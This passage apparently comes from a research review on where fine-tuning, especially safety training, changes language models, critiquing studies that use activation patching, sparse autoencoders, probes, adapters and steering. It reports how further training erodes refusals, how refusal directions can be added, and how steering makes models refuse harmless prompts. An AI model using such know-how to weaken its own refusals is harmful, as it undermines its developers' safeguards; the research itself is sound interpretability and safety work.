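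Comparing a direction across versions of a model can still show what training changed. Du and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and with intermediate versions that had received only supervised fine-tuning. In Llama-3.1-8B, the direction that separates true from false statements was nearly the same in all three versions, but the base model's refusal direction differed from those of the other two.

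One experiment tested the difference by adding refusal directions to the instruction-tuned model while it read harmless prompts. The model refused all of them with its own direction added and 98% with the intermediate version's direction. The base model's direction had almost no effect, with 8% refused. But that direction made the intermediate version refuse 85% of harmless prompts, so the base model's direction can keep some influence after training even when the similarity between directions is low.

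Du and colleagues also used activation patching to map the layers and tokens where the models process simple facts. The maps for the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama correlated at 0.98 or higher. Training seems to have acted selectively, changing refusal a good deal while leaving the location of factual knowledge almost unchanged.

In the same experiments, Du and colleagues found that copying activations about facts from the base model into a trained version nearly always worked, but copying in the other direction often failed. Many studies of safety training patch from the more trained model into the less trained one, so a low recovery might mean only that the recipient can't use the donor's activations.

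*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) tests whether safety has its own subspace, meaning a set of directions separate from those used for general learning. It finds no linearly distinct safety subspace in either weights or activations, including in layer-by-layer analysis. This is evidence that safety is mixed with other functions, though people sometimes misread it as evidence that safety is spread throughout the network. The finding would also fit a small group of neurons that serves both safety and helpfulness, like the one Chen and colleagues describe.

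For patching, the mixing may be the bigger problem, because a patch that restores refusals will probably also copy part of something else.

### Early layers

Two studies from 2026 seem to contradict each other about which layers safety training affects most. Chopra (May 2026) concludes in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* that it disrupts early layers most.

Chopra used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of features. In the basic version, an activation vector x becomes a much longer list c, from which the autoencoder rebuilds an approximation x̂:

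c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each row of M is the direction of one feature. Training makes x̂ close to x while keeping most entries of c at zero. Researchers hope each feature will then correspond to something a person can recognize, such as legal disclaimers or Python code. The largest autoencoders in this study turned 1,152 numbers into 262,144 features.

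Chopra trained four copies of Gemma 3 1B IT, which was already instruction-tuned, one each on refusing harmful requests, mathematics, logical inference and using software tools. Chopra then compared the residual stream before and after training at layers 7, 13 and 22 of 26.

The activations barely changed direction, with cosine similarities of at least 0.96. The feature lists changed much more, probably because each feature has a threshold, so a slight change in the activation can switch it on or off. For the copy trained on refusals, the similarity between the old and new feature lists was 0.90 at layer 7, 0.88 at layer 13 and 0.71 at layer 22. By this measure, safety training changed the late layer most, as did the other three kinds of training.

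The claim about early layers comes from a count of features that switched on or off. The count for safety was 30 at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, while no other task had a higher count at layer 7 than at layer 22. But the procedure largely determines these numbers. It finds the main directions in which activations moved, flags those that switch unusually many features, and lists the ten most affected features for each flagged direction. The counts of 30 and 10 therefore reflect three flagged directions and one. A direction is also flagged as unusual only relative to others in the same layer, so the count is weak evidence of which layer changed more.

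The AI model that labeled the 30 early features linked only two of them to safety, and Chopra didn't test whether any of the changes affected refusals. The result can be read as a hint that early changes have a different shape in safety training, but it doesn't show that safety training acts mainly in the early layers.

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) found in *Feature Drift* that autoencoders trained on base models could reconstruct the activations of chat models about as well as those of the base models. After fine-tuning, some base-model features began to activate on harmful instructions, and interventions on these features confirmed that they mediate refusal. Fine-tuning may therefore build refusal mostly by using existing features in new circumstances, which resembles the wrappers that Jain and colleagues found in small models.

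### The last layer

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) compared a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to refuse harmful requests with the same model after further training on ordinary, harmless instructions. The later version refused much less often.

Guo and colleagues copied the residual stream from the safer version into the later one, one layer at a time, at the position where the answer begins. They scored the result by the refusal margin, the highest logit among words that begin refusals minus the highest among words that begin compliant answers. Recovery rose with depth and reached 96.9% at the last layer. They take this as evidence that the final layer's computation is the dominant cause of the change.

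But a last-layer patch would recover nearly everything no matter which layers training had changed. The residual stream adds up the outputs of all the layers, so at the end of the network it carries the effect of every earlier change. If training had altered only layer 1, the patch would still recover 100%. The missing 3.1% presumably comes from changes to the final normalization and the output matrix, the only parts of the network that come after the patch.

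The rise with depth doesn't locate the change either, because Guo and colleagues patched only one token position. Suppose the safer model's layer 1 writes a warning signal at a word in the prompt, and further training removes that signal. Layer 2 is the same in both models and copies the signal to the position where the answer begins. Layer 3 does nothing, and the refusal margin equals the signal at that position.

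| Layer after which the stream is copied | Recovery |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 100% |

The only change was in layer 1, the only layer where the patch has no effect. In a real model, many attention layers move information from the prompt to the answer, so recovery would rise gradually, as it did in this experiment. The curve shows how much of the relevant information has reached the answer by each layer. Because blanket refusal depended so strongly on the cache in Loos and Eberle's lightly trained models, changes at earlier tokens are a serious possibility here.

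The reverse patch also can't locate where the difference between the models begins. Copying the later model's final residual stream into the safer model removed the preference for refusing, but it would have done so wherever the difference began.

### Curvature

Guo and colleagues also have evidence for late layers that doesn't depend on patching. They measured how sharply the log-probability of a refusal responds to small changes in each weight matrix. For each matrix, they computed the Fisher information, which summarizes the squared gradients over many examples, and took its largest eigenvalue as the sharpness. High sharpness means that a small change to the weights in at least one direction would strongly affect refusals.

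After the further training, sharpness for refusals rose 11.2-fold in the last layer's MLP output matrix and fell in the middle layers. For answers to science questions, it rose only about 1.2-fold in the same matrix. These measurements are better evidence about depth than the patching result because they concern particular weights and don't accumulate from layer to layer.

Sharpness is still indirect evidence, because it measures how sensitive refusals are to a matrix, and a matrix can become more sensitive without having caused the change in behavior. Gradients of a log-probability also tend to be larger when the answer is unlikely. Further training had made refusals much less likely, while accuracy on the science questions fell only from 91% to 77%, so some of the gap between 11.2 and 1.2 may reflect how much each behavior changed. But that wouldn't explain why sharpness rose at the end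 of the network and fell in the middle. A more direct test would be to restore only the last layer's weights and count how many refusals return.

Chopra asked which features change when a small Gemma model learns to refuse, while Guo and colleagues asked how deep in a larger Llama model one must patch to restore refusals after it has lost them. Their results don't really contradict each other, because an early change that later layers carry forward would produce both. Neither study identifies the layers where safety training changed the computation that leads to refusal.

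### One middle layer

The same reasoning casts doubt on a claim in *Alignment is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) about the network's middle layers. Chaudhury copied activations from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct into the base version, one whole layer at a time, using 80 pairs of answers that people had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. The score was the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. Chaudhury reports that the effect was concentrated in the middle layers, especially layer 8 of 16, and that early and late layers contributed little.

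If the patch replaced the full residual stream at every token, it is strange that the effect was small at the last layer and larger at layer 8. Patching the last layer should nearly reproduce the instruction-tuned model, so its effect should be close to the whole lift in preference for the chosen answers. A small effect there would mean that the lift was small, and a larger effect at layer 8 would mean that the patched model preferred the chosen answers more strongly than the instruction-tuned model did. Such an overshoot is a reason to suspect that the patch put the model in an unrealistic state.

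Chaudhury also used a regression to predict the size of the effect from the distance between the two models' activations at each layer. Only layer 8 had a non-zero coefficient, and it was negative (−0.18), so the effect was smaller when the models differed more at that layer. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the difference at layer 8 produces the preference. Such regressions also tend to keep only one of several similar variables, and neighboring layers usually have similar activations.

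The score also depends on answer length, because it sums log-probabilities over whole answers. A patch that makes all text less probable will raise the score whenever the rejected answer is longer. The comparison is between a base model and an instruction-tuned one, so any effect could come from learning to chat as easily as from learning to be safe. Chaudhury acknowledges that one pair of models and a small sample can't establish a general pattern.

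### Recognizing harm without refusing

A model may fail to refuse a harmful request because it no longer detects that the request is harmful, or because it detects the harm and answers anyway. Safety training would have to act in different places to prevent these two failures.

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, studied Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters that had become less safe after training on reasoning problems. At every layer, they trained two linear classifiers, called probes, on the model's activations, one to predict whether a request was harmful and the other to predict whether the model would refuse it.

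After the reasoning training, the harmfulness probe was still 98% accurate. At every layer, the refusal probe did no better than always guessing the more common outcome. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models still detect harmful requests but no longer act on that information.

The second half of that conclusion is too strong. The smaller model went from fulfilling 10% of harmful requests to 20%, and the larger from 13% to 25%, so neither complied with more than a quarter of them. But a linear probe could no longer predict which requests a model would refuse. The models might still decide whether to refuse in a way the probe can't read, or decide after they have started writing. A probe can also detect harmful requests from their vocabulary, whether or not the model uses that information.

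Guo and colleagues' experiments support the same general picture with different methods. In their weakened Llama model, the logits of refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but those of compliant words rose earlier and went higher. Ten safety examples fully restored refusals. So few examples seem unlikely to have taught the model to recognize harm from scratch.

Zhu and colleagues also measured how much each layer's activations had changed on harmful requests and divided this by the change on harmless ones, which helps to separate safety from general effects of training. The ratio peaked in layers 20 to 26 of the smaller model, which has 36, and in layers 15 to 19 of the larger one, which has 28. In the last seven layers of the larger model, activations changed less on harmful requests than on harmless ones. This comparison involved no patching, and none of the Gemma,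 Ministral and larger Qwen models they tested met their criterion of becoming less safe while still reasoning as well as before. Still, the results give some reason to doubt that everything specific to safety happens in the last layers.

### Narrow training as a stand-in

Some striking recoveries come from models trained on a single narrow subject. In an exploratory experiment, a researcher took a Qwen2.5-7B model that had learned to give bad medical advice and searched 1,008 units (attention heads and slices of MLP blocks) for ones that would repair it. The search selected 17 attention heads in layers 12 to 19.

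The researcher copied these heads' activations from the original model into the fine-tuned one. An AI judge that was not told which model wrote each answer rated 27 of the patched model's 36 answers as safe, compared with 3 before patching and 30 for the original model. Patching therefore recovered 24 of the 27 safe answers lost after fine-tuning. In Llama-3.1-8B, a similar search found 14 units, and patching them raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the original.

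This doesn't show that training stored the bad advice in the 17 heads. According to the researcher, training changed only the output matrices of MLP blocks. If so, the heads had the same weights in both models, and their activations differed only because their inputs did. They would be passing on changes made in the MLP blocks, much as the middle-layer heads pass on information in Sun and colleagues' study of instruction following.

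The patch wasn't specific to medicine either. It raised the model's score on unrelated science questions by 4.3 logits, while patching a random set of 17 units raised it by 0.2. Without any patching, three examples of safe answers in the prompt produced 23 safe answers out of 36, although nine of the rest were unsafe, compared with one unsafe answer after the patch. Good advice was evidently easy to restore, which may be why patching so few heads was enough.

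*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gives a reason to expect such results from narrow training in particular. It examines 33 narrowly trained models, including Qwen and Llama models trained on bad medical advice. The average difference between the original and fine-tuned activations revealed the subject of the training, even on the first few tokens of random web text. An AI agent with access to these differences identified the general aim of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models.

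The model probably learns a constant shift that it applies to everything because every training example shares a subject. Such a shift should be unusually easy to copy with a few patches. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the shift, though some of the models then learned their intended behavior less well. According to the paper, narrowly trained models may be poor stand-ins for models trained more broadly, such as chat-tuned ones.

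The warning applies to much of the evidence on safety. Chopra's safety data contained only harmful requests, and Guo and colleagues strengthened their models with thousands of explicit refusals. Developers of real assistants train them to refuse some requests and answer many others, including harmless ones that sound dangerous. We should expect this to require more than a constant shift, and so perhaps to involve more components. Zhou's finding that late layers depend strongly on early ones in instruction-tuned models supports this expectation.

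The most plausible view at present is that safety training shifts nearly every component a little, but a few percent of the components account for most of the effect on refusals. Chen and colleagues' results support this directly, but their training method couldn't change attention weights. It is not yet known whether the same holds for a broadly trained assistant.

### An experiment that could decide it

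A decisive experiment would need a better-matched pair of models. Researchers could fully fine-tune one copy of a base model on a broad mixture of instructions that includes harmful requests with refusals. They would fully fine-tune a control copy on the same mixture, but with harmless requests and ordinary answers in place of the harmful requests and refusals. Two further runs on identical data would show how much two models differ by chance.

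The researchers would then transfer weights between the two copies, one component at a time and in growing sets. They would use weights rather than activations because transferred activations would also carry changes made in earlier layers. They would do this in both directions and score the resulting hybrids' complete answers to new requests. Some requests should sound dangerous but be harmless, so that a hybrid that refuses everything doesn't count as a success.

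The change would count as concentrated if, for example, moving 5% of the components into the control restored 90% of the difference, and giving the safety-trained copy the control's versions of those components removed about as much. It would count as widespread if recovery grew roughly in proportion to the number of components moved, and chosen sets did little better than random sets from the same layers. If the two directions gave very different results, much of the effect would depend on combinations of components, and neither description would fit.

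To settle the question of depth, researchers could train two more copies of the model, one in which safety training can change only the first third of the layers and one in which it can change only the last third, so that they know in advance where the changes are. Copying the whole residual stream after the last layer should recover nearly all of the training's effect in both copies, so it couldn't distinguish them. A method that identified the correct third in both copies could then be used on the fully trained model.

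## Whether a located component predicts the effect of editing or retraining

Developers usually want to locate a behavior so that they can change it there. A practical test of a localization claim is therefore whether changing the located component alters the behavior more easily, or with fewer side effects, than changing another component of the same size. Without this comparison, a successful edit is not evidence that the chosen component has a special role in the behavior, because the edit might have worked almost anywhere.

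### Tracing a fact and editing it

The best-known result on this question is negative. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model with 28 layers, using 652 facts it already knew.

They located each fact by causal tracing, a form of denoising. For a fact such as Paris being in France, they added random noise to the token vectors for "Paris" to lower the probability the model gave to "France". They then restored the clean outputs of five neighboring MLP blocks at one token. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that this restoration recovers.

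Next, they edited the same fact with ROME, a method that makes a small calculated change to one MLP weight matrix so that the model gives a chosen false answer. They measured success by

(new probability of the false answer − old probability) / (1 − old probability)

A layer's tracing effect barely predicted how well editing that layer worked. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

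ROME alone may not be a fair test, because its average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left tracing little variation to explain. Hase and colleagues also repeated the comparison with three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these conditions, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

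Tracing helped most in predicting the effect of an edit, though still very little, when the researchers trained the model to give the right answer with the noise still on the subject's name. This is almost the same setup as tracing itself, and nobody would need such an edit in practice.

Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing shows where information about a fact passes during a run, which is different from showing which change to the weights would best alter the output. An edit at one layer may override what other layers contribute. They don't conclude that tracing is wrong. It also correctly pointed to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

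This reply seems right, but it rules out a popular way of confirming localization claims. In many studies, researchers edit the component they have located and treat the expected change in behavior as support. Edits to GPT-J succeeded at nearly every layer, including layers where tracing found little sign of the fact, so a successful edit could not have confirmed the location.

The experiment compared prompts within one model and tested only short factual statements. It doesn't show whether cross-model patching is equally uninformative about retraining, which would have to be tested separately.

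### From a patch to a trained adapter

Suppose that patching a few components into the base model restores what fine-tuning added. Could we get the same result by training only the weights near those components? Asiaee proves a bound that separates this question into two parts. For an adapter that changes only those weights,

adapter's loss ≤ fine-tuned model's loss + √2 × (patching gap + imitation gap)

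The patching gap is the average distance between the hybrid run's logits and the fine-tuned model's. The imitation gap is the average distance between the adapter's logits and the hybrid's. By the triangle inequality, the average distance between the adapter's logits and the fine-tuned model's is at most the sum of the two gaps. The proof then uses the fact that moving the logits by some distance changes the loss by at most √2 times that distance.

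If both gaps were 0.1, the adapter's loss would be at most 0.28 nats above the fine-tuned model's. Choosing better components can shrink the patching gap, but the imitation gap also depends on what the adapter can compute, which patching doesn't test. The bound describes an adapter that already imitates the hybrid. Training may fail to find that adapter, and Asiaee adds two more error terms for limited data and imperfect optimization.

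The guarantee works in only one direction, since an adapter with large gaps may still do well by learning the task in a different way. The bound can also be very loose. For example, adding 1 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens it moves the logit vector a distance of about 224.

Asiaee didn't measure either gap. The high recoveries reported earlier don't show that the patching gap is small, because a hybrid can match the fine-tuned model's score with different logits. The theorem therefore explains how good localization could fail to produce a good adapter, but it doesn't predict how well any of the adapters in the paper will perform.

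### Adapters with equal budgets

Asiaee tested the question directly by training LoRA adapters on selected blocks of Pythia-410M, where a block is one layer's attention heads and MLP together. The model has 24 blocks. There were five ways to choose which ones to train:

- the blocks containing the heads that ranked highest in patching
- random blocks
- the blocks whose weights had moved most in full fine-tuning
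- the blocks whose activations differed most between the task and other tasks
- all 24 blocks, at a lower rank to keep the number of trained parameters the same

The selective adapters covered a quarter, half or three quarters of the blocks at rank 4, 8 or 16, which gave nine budgets from about 393,000 to 4.7 million parameters. Across three tasks and three training runs, Asiaee trained 405 adapters, each on 256 examples. The table gives the test loss averaged over the nine budgets, and lower is better.

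| Blocks trained | GSM8K | MMLU | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by patching | 1.310 | 0.727 | 1.178 |
| Random | 1.278 | 0.730 | 1.192 |
| Largest weight change | 1.278 | 0.739 | 1.226 |
| Largest activation difference | 1.299 | 0.733 | 1.222 |
| All 24 | 1.227 | 0.727 | 1.296 |

On the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, training the blocks chosen by patching gave the worst results, and training every block gave the best. On the other two tasks, the blocks chosen by patching beat randomly chosen blocks in all three runs, but the average margins of 0.003 and 0.014 were smaller than the variation between runs.

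The choice of blocks should matter more when the adapter can change only a few of them. Asiaee therefore also trained adapters on one, two or three blocks for MMLU and PubMedQA. On both tasks, adapters on random blocks did slightly better than adapters on blocks chosen by patching, although the difference could easily be due to chance.

However, this didn't test the components that patching had ranked highest. Asiaee chose blocks using only attention-head scores, but most of the top-ranked components under exact scoring were MLP blocks. At the largest budgets, Asiaee trained 18 of the 24 blocks, so any two selections of that size shared most of their blocks. Much of the improvement on MMLU and PubMedQA also came from learning when to stop, which may be easy to learn almost anywhere in the network.

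The experiment is good evidence that these head scores are a poor guide to where to train. It is weaker evidence about the few MLP blocks that recovered most of the lift. Training adapters on those blocks would be a fairer test.

One smaller comparison favors finer targeting. For PubMedQA, Asiaee trained an adapter on just the top-ranked head in each of 18 blocks. Its average loss was 1.010, compared with 1.287 for an adapter of nearly the same size that covered the whole blocks. But one of the three runs showed no difference, and Asiaee did not compare the top-ranked heads with randomly chosen ones. Both adapters answered yes to every question.

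### Merging models by component

Scores from weight patching, which measure how much a component's fine-tuned weights help when moved into the base model, have a more encouraging record. Sun and colleagues used them to merge several specialized models into one. For each head or neuron, they set negative scores to zero and gave each specialist a share of

specialist's score / sum of all specialists' scores

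They then multiplied each specialist's weight changes by its share and added them to the base model. If two specialists score 0.3 and 0.1 on a neuron, the merged neuron gets 75% of the first one's change and 25% of the second's. If neither has a positive score, the merged neuron gets half of each change.

The specialists were versions of Llama 2 13B trained for instruction following, mathematics and code. Sun and colleagues compared their method with six others, including plain averaging, on six benchmarks. The last two columns below exclude one of these benchmarks, IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check.

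| Specialists merged | Component scores | Best other method | Component scores, no IFEval | Best other method, no IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and instructions | 37.8 | 34.5 | 34.5 | 34.8 |
| Code and mathematics | 33.2 | 33.7 | 34.9 | 35.7 |
| Instructions and mathematics | 37.7 | 36.7 | 37.6 | 37.9 |
| All three | 37.8 | 37.0 | 36.9 | 38.1 |

Merging by component scores had the best average in three of the four combinations, but only because of IFEval. On the other five benchmarks, at least one existing method did better in every combination. The six instructions in Sun and colleagues' localization experiments also came from IFEval, so the scores may have been particularly well suited to it.

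The method's merger of the code and instruction models scored 54.0 on IFEval, a puzzlingly large gain over the instruction model's 35.5. Even plain averaging of the two models scored 40.3. The method must therefore do more than preserve the instruction model's existing skill.

Part of the gain might not depend on the scores being right. Plain averaging of two models halves every change, but this method can keep a change at full strength when only one specialist has a positive score. Shuffling the scores among components before merging would show how much keeping changes at full strength helps by itself, but the main comparison doesn't include this control.

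Weight patching should predict the effect of merging better than activation patching predicts the effect of training, because a merge reuses the weight changes that the researcher scored, while training an adapter means learning new ones.

### Repairing refusals

A safety repair needs to work on prompts other than the one that exposed the problem, and it shouldn't make the model refuse harmless questions. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PatchBench* with 400 harmful requests that eight models had answered, 50 per model. They selected clear failures from 27,870 prompts in existing collections, using an automatic classifier, comparisons by a language model and manual review.

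For each request, another language model wrote 29 related prompts. Nineteen were harmful variants, such as paraphrases, translations and misspellings. The other ten were harmless, with five using the same structure as the request and five reusing its dangerous words. A good repair should make the model refuse the original request and its harmful variants but answer the harmless prompts.

The four methods tested are forms of steering, although the title refers to activation patching. They add a calculated vector to the residual stream, mainly in middle layers chosen in advance, instead of copying an activation from a donor run. The results therefore concern the side effects of changing activations and don't show whether patching had found the right components.

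- AST adds a refusal direction to every prompt.
- CAST adds the same direction, but only if the prompt's activations match a learned pattern for harmful requests.
- AdaSteer adjusts the strength for each prompt.
- AlphaSteer learns a change designed to vanish on harmless prompts.

The averages for four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters were:

| Method | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
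|---|---|---|
| No steering | 30.4% | 98.4% |
| AlphaSteer | 79.8% | 89.7% |
| AdaSteer | 85.3% | 83.1% |
| AST | 90.2% | 51.5% |
| CAST | 72.5% | 80.3% |

All four methods generalized to many harmful variants, but they also led to refusals of harmless prompts. AST led to refusals of nearly half the harmless prompts, compared with about a fifth for CAST, which uses the same refusal direction at the same strength. Knowing which direction produces refusals is therefore not enough to predict how many harmless prompts will be refused when it is used.

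General tests can miss this damage. On Llama-3.1-8B, CAST reduced MMLU accuracy by only 0.07 percentage points, but the model answered 70.8% of harmless neighboring prompts, down from 97.1%.

The side effects also varied between models, so a developer can't assume that a method's results on one model will hold on another. The four smaller models answered the most harmless prompts on average with AlphaSteer, but the much larger Llama-4-Scout answered the fewest with it, at 74.8%. With AST, Llama-4-Scout answered 94.5% of the harmless prompts but refused only 62.5% of the harmful ones.

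These figures may be somewhat optimistic, because Canesse and colleagues tuned the methods on separate prompts of the same kinds. The same related prompts could be used to test a repair to components located by patching. To test the location as well as the repair, researchers would need to make an equally strong change to other components and compare the side effects.

### Predicting components before training

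The experiments so far used scores from models that had already learned the behavior. A developer choosing which weights to train has only the base model, which may not yet have any mechanism for the new task. The developer could train it briefly and then locate the important components, but Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, argue that attribution scores from a partly tuned model can't simply replace those from the final model.

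An attribution score is an activation difference times a gradient, and training can change both. Suppose component A always scores 1. For component B, the activation difference and the gradient both equal 2t, where t runs from 0 at the start of training to 1 at the end, so its score is 4t². A tenth of the way through training, B scores 0.04 and looks unimportant. By the end it scores 4, four times A's score.

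The paper's formal argument is less convincing than this example, in which activation differences change linearly with the weights and the early score is still badly wrong. According to the argument, the early score would be good enough under that condition. The derivation seems to treat the short step to the partly tuned model as the whole path to the final one.

The proposed solution is to extrapolate. The researchers train briefly on 1% of the data, at 1% of the usual learning rate, to find the direction in which the weights begin to move. They multiply that movement by a number K to guess where training will end, then estimate the final score as

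current score + ½ × (slope now + slope at the guessed end) × distance

The slope is how quickly the component's score changes as the weights move in that direction. For component B, the slope is 8t, so it is 0 at the start and 8 at the end. The estimate is 0 + ½ × (0 + 8) × 1 = 4, which is correct. If K is too small and the guess stops halfway, the estimate is only 1, the same as A's. The researchers average over ten values of K to depend less on any one guess.

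The method was tested on Mistral-7B by training only the 20% of individual weights with the highest scores. Accuracy on arithmetic questions was 98.8% with extrapolated scores, 87.2% with scores from the partly tuned model, 55.8% with scores from the base model and 43.8% with weights chosen at random. The partly tuned model's scores were quite useful, although they worked less well on harder arithmetic.

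Training all the weights reached only 15.7%, close to the rate expected from guessing among seven options. This suggests that full training failed badly on this task, so some of the selective methods' advantage may come from avoiding that failure. The differences among the selective methods are better evidence that the choice of weights mattered.

The predictions of which components would matter were less accurate. Across four language tasks, 28% to 36% of the predicted top 50 components were also in the fully fine-tuned model's top 50, compared with 18% to 24% for the base and partly tuned models. Extrapolation helped, but it still missed about two thirds of the top 50.

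The method also wasn't purely predictive, because Chen and colleagues chose the range of K for each task by checking which values best matched a model they had already fully fine-tuned. They found a pattern that could replace this step. Values from 10 to 80 worked well for tasks the base model almost always failed, and values below 10 worked well for tasks it could already partly do.

Even for the top-ranked components, the current score was at most a tenth of the extrapolated change. The ranking therefore depends far more on how training is expected to alter each component than on what the component does in the base model. That may be why these scores were a much better guide for training than Asiaee's head scores, although the two studies also used different models, tasks and units of selection.
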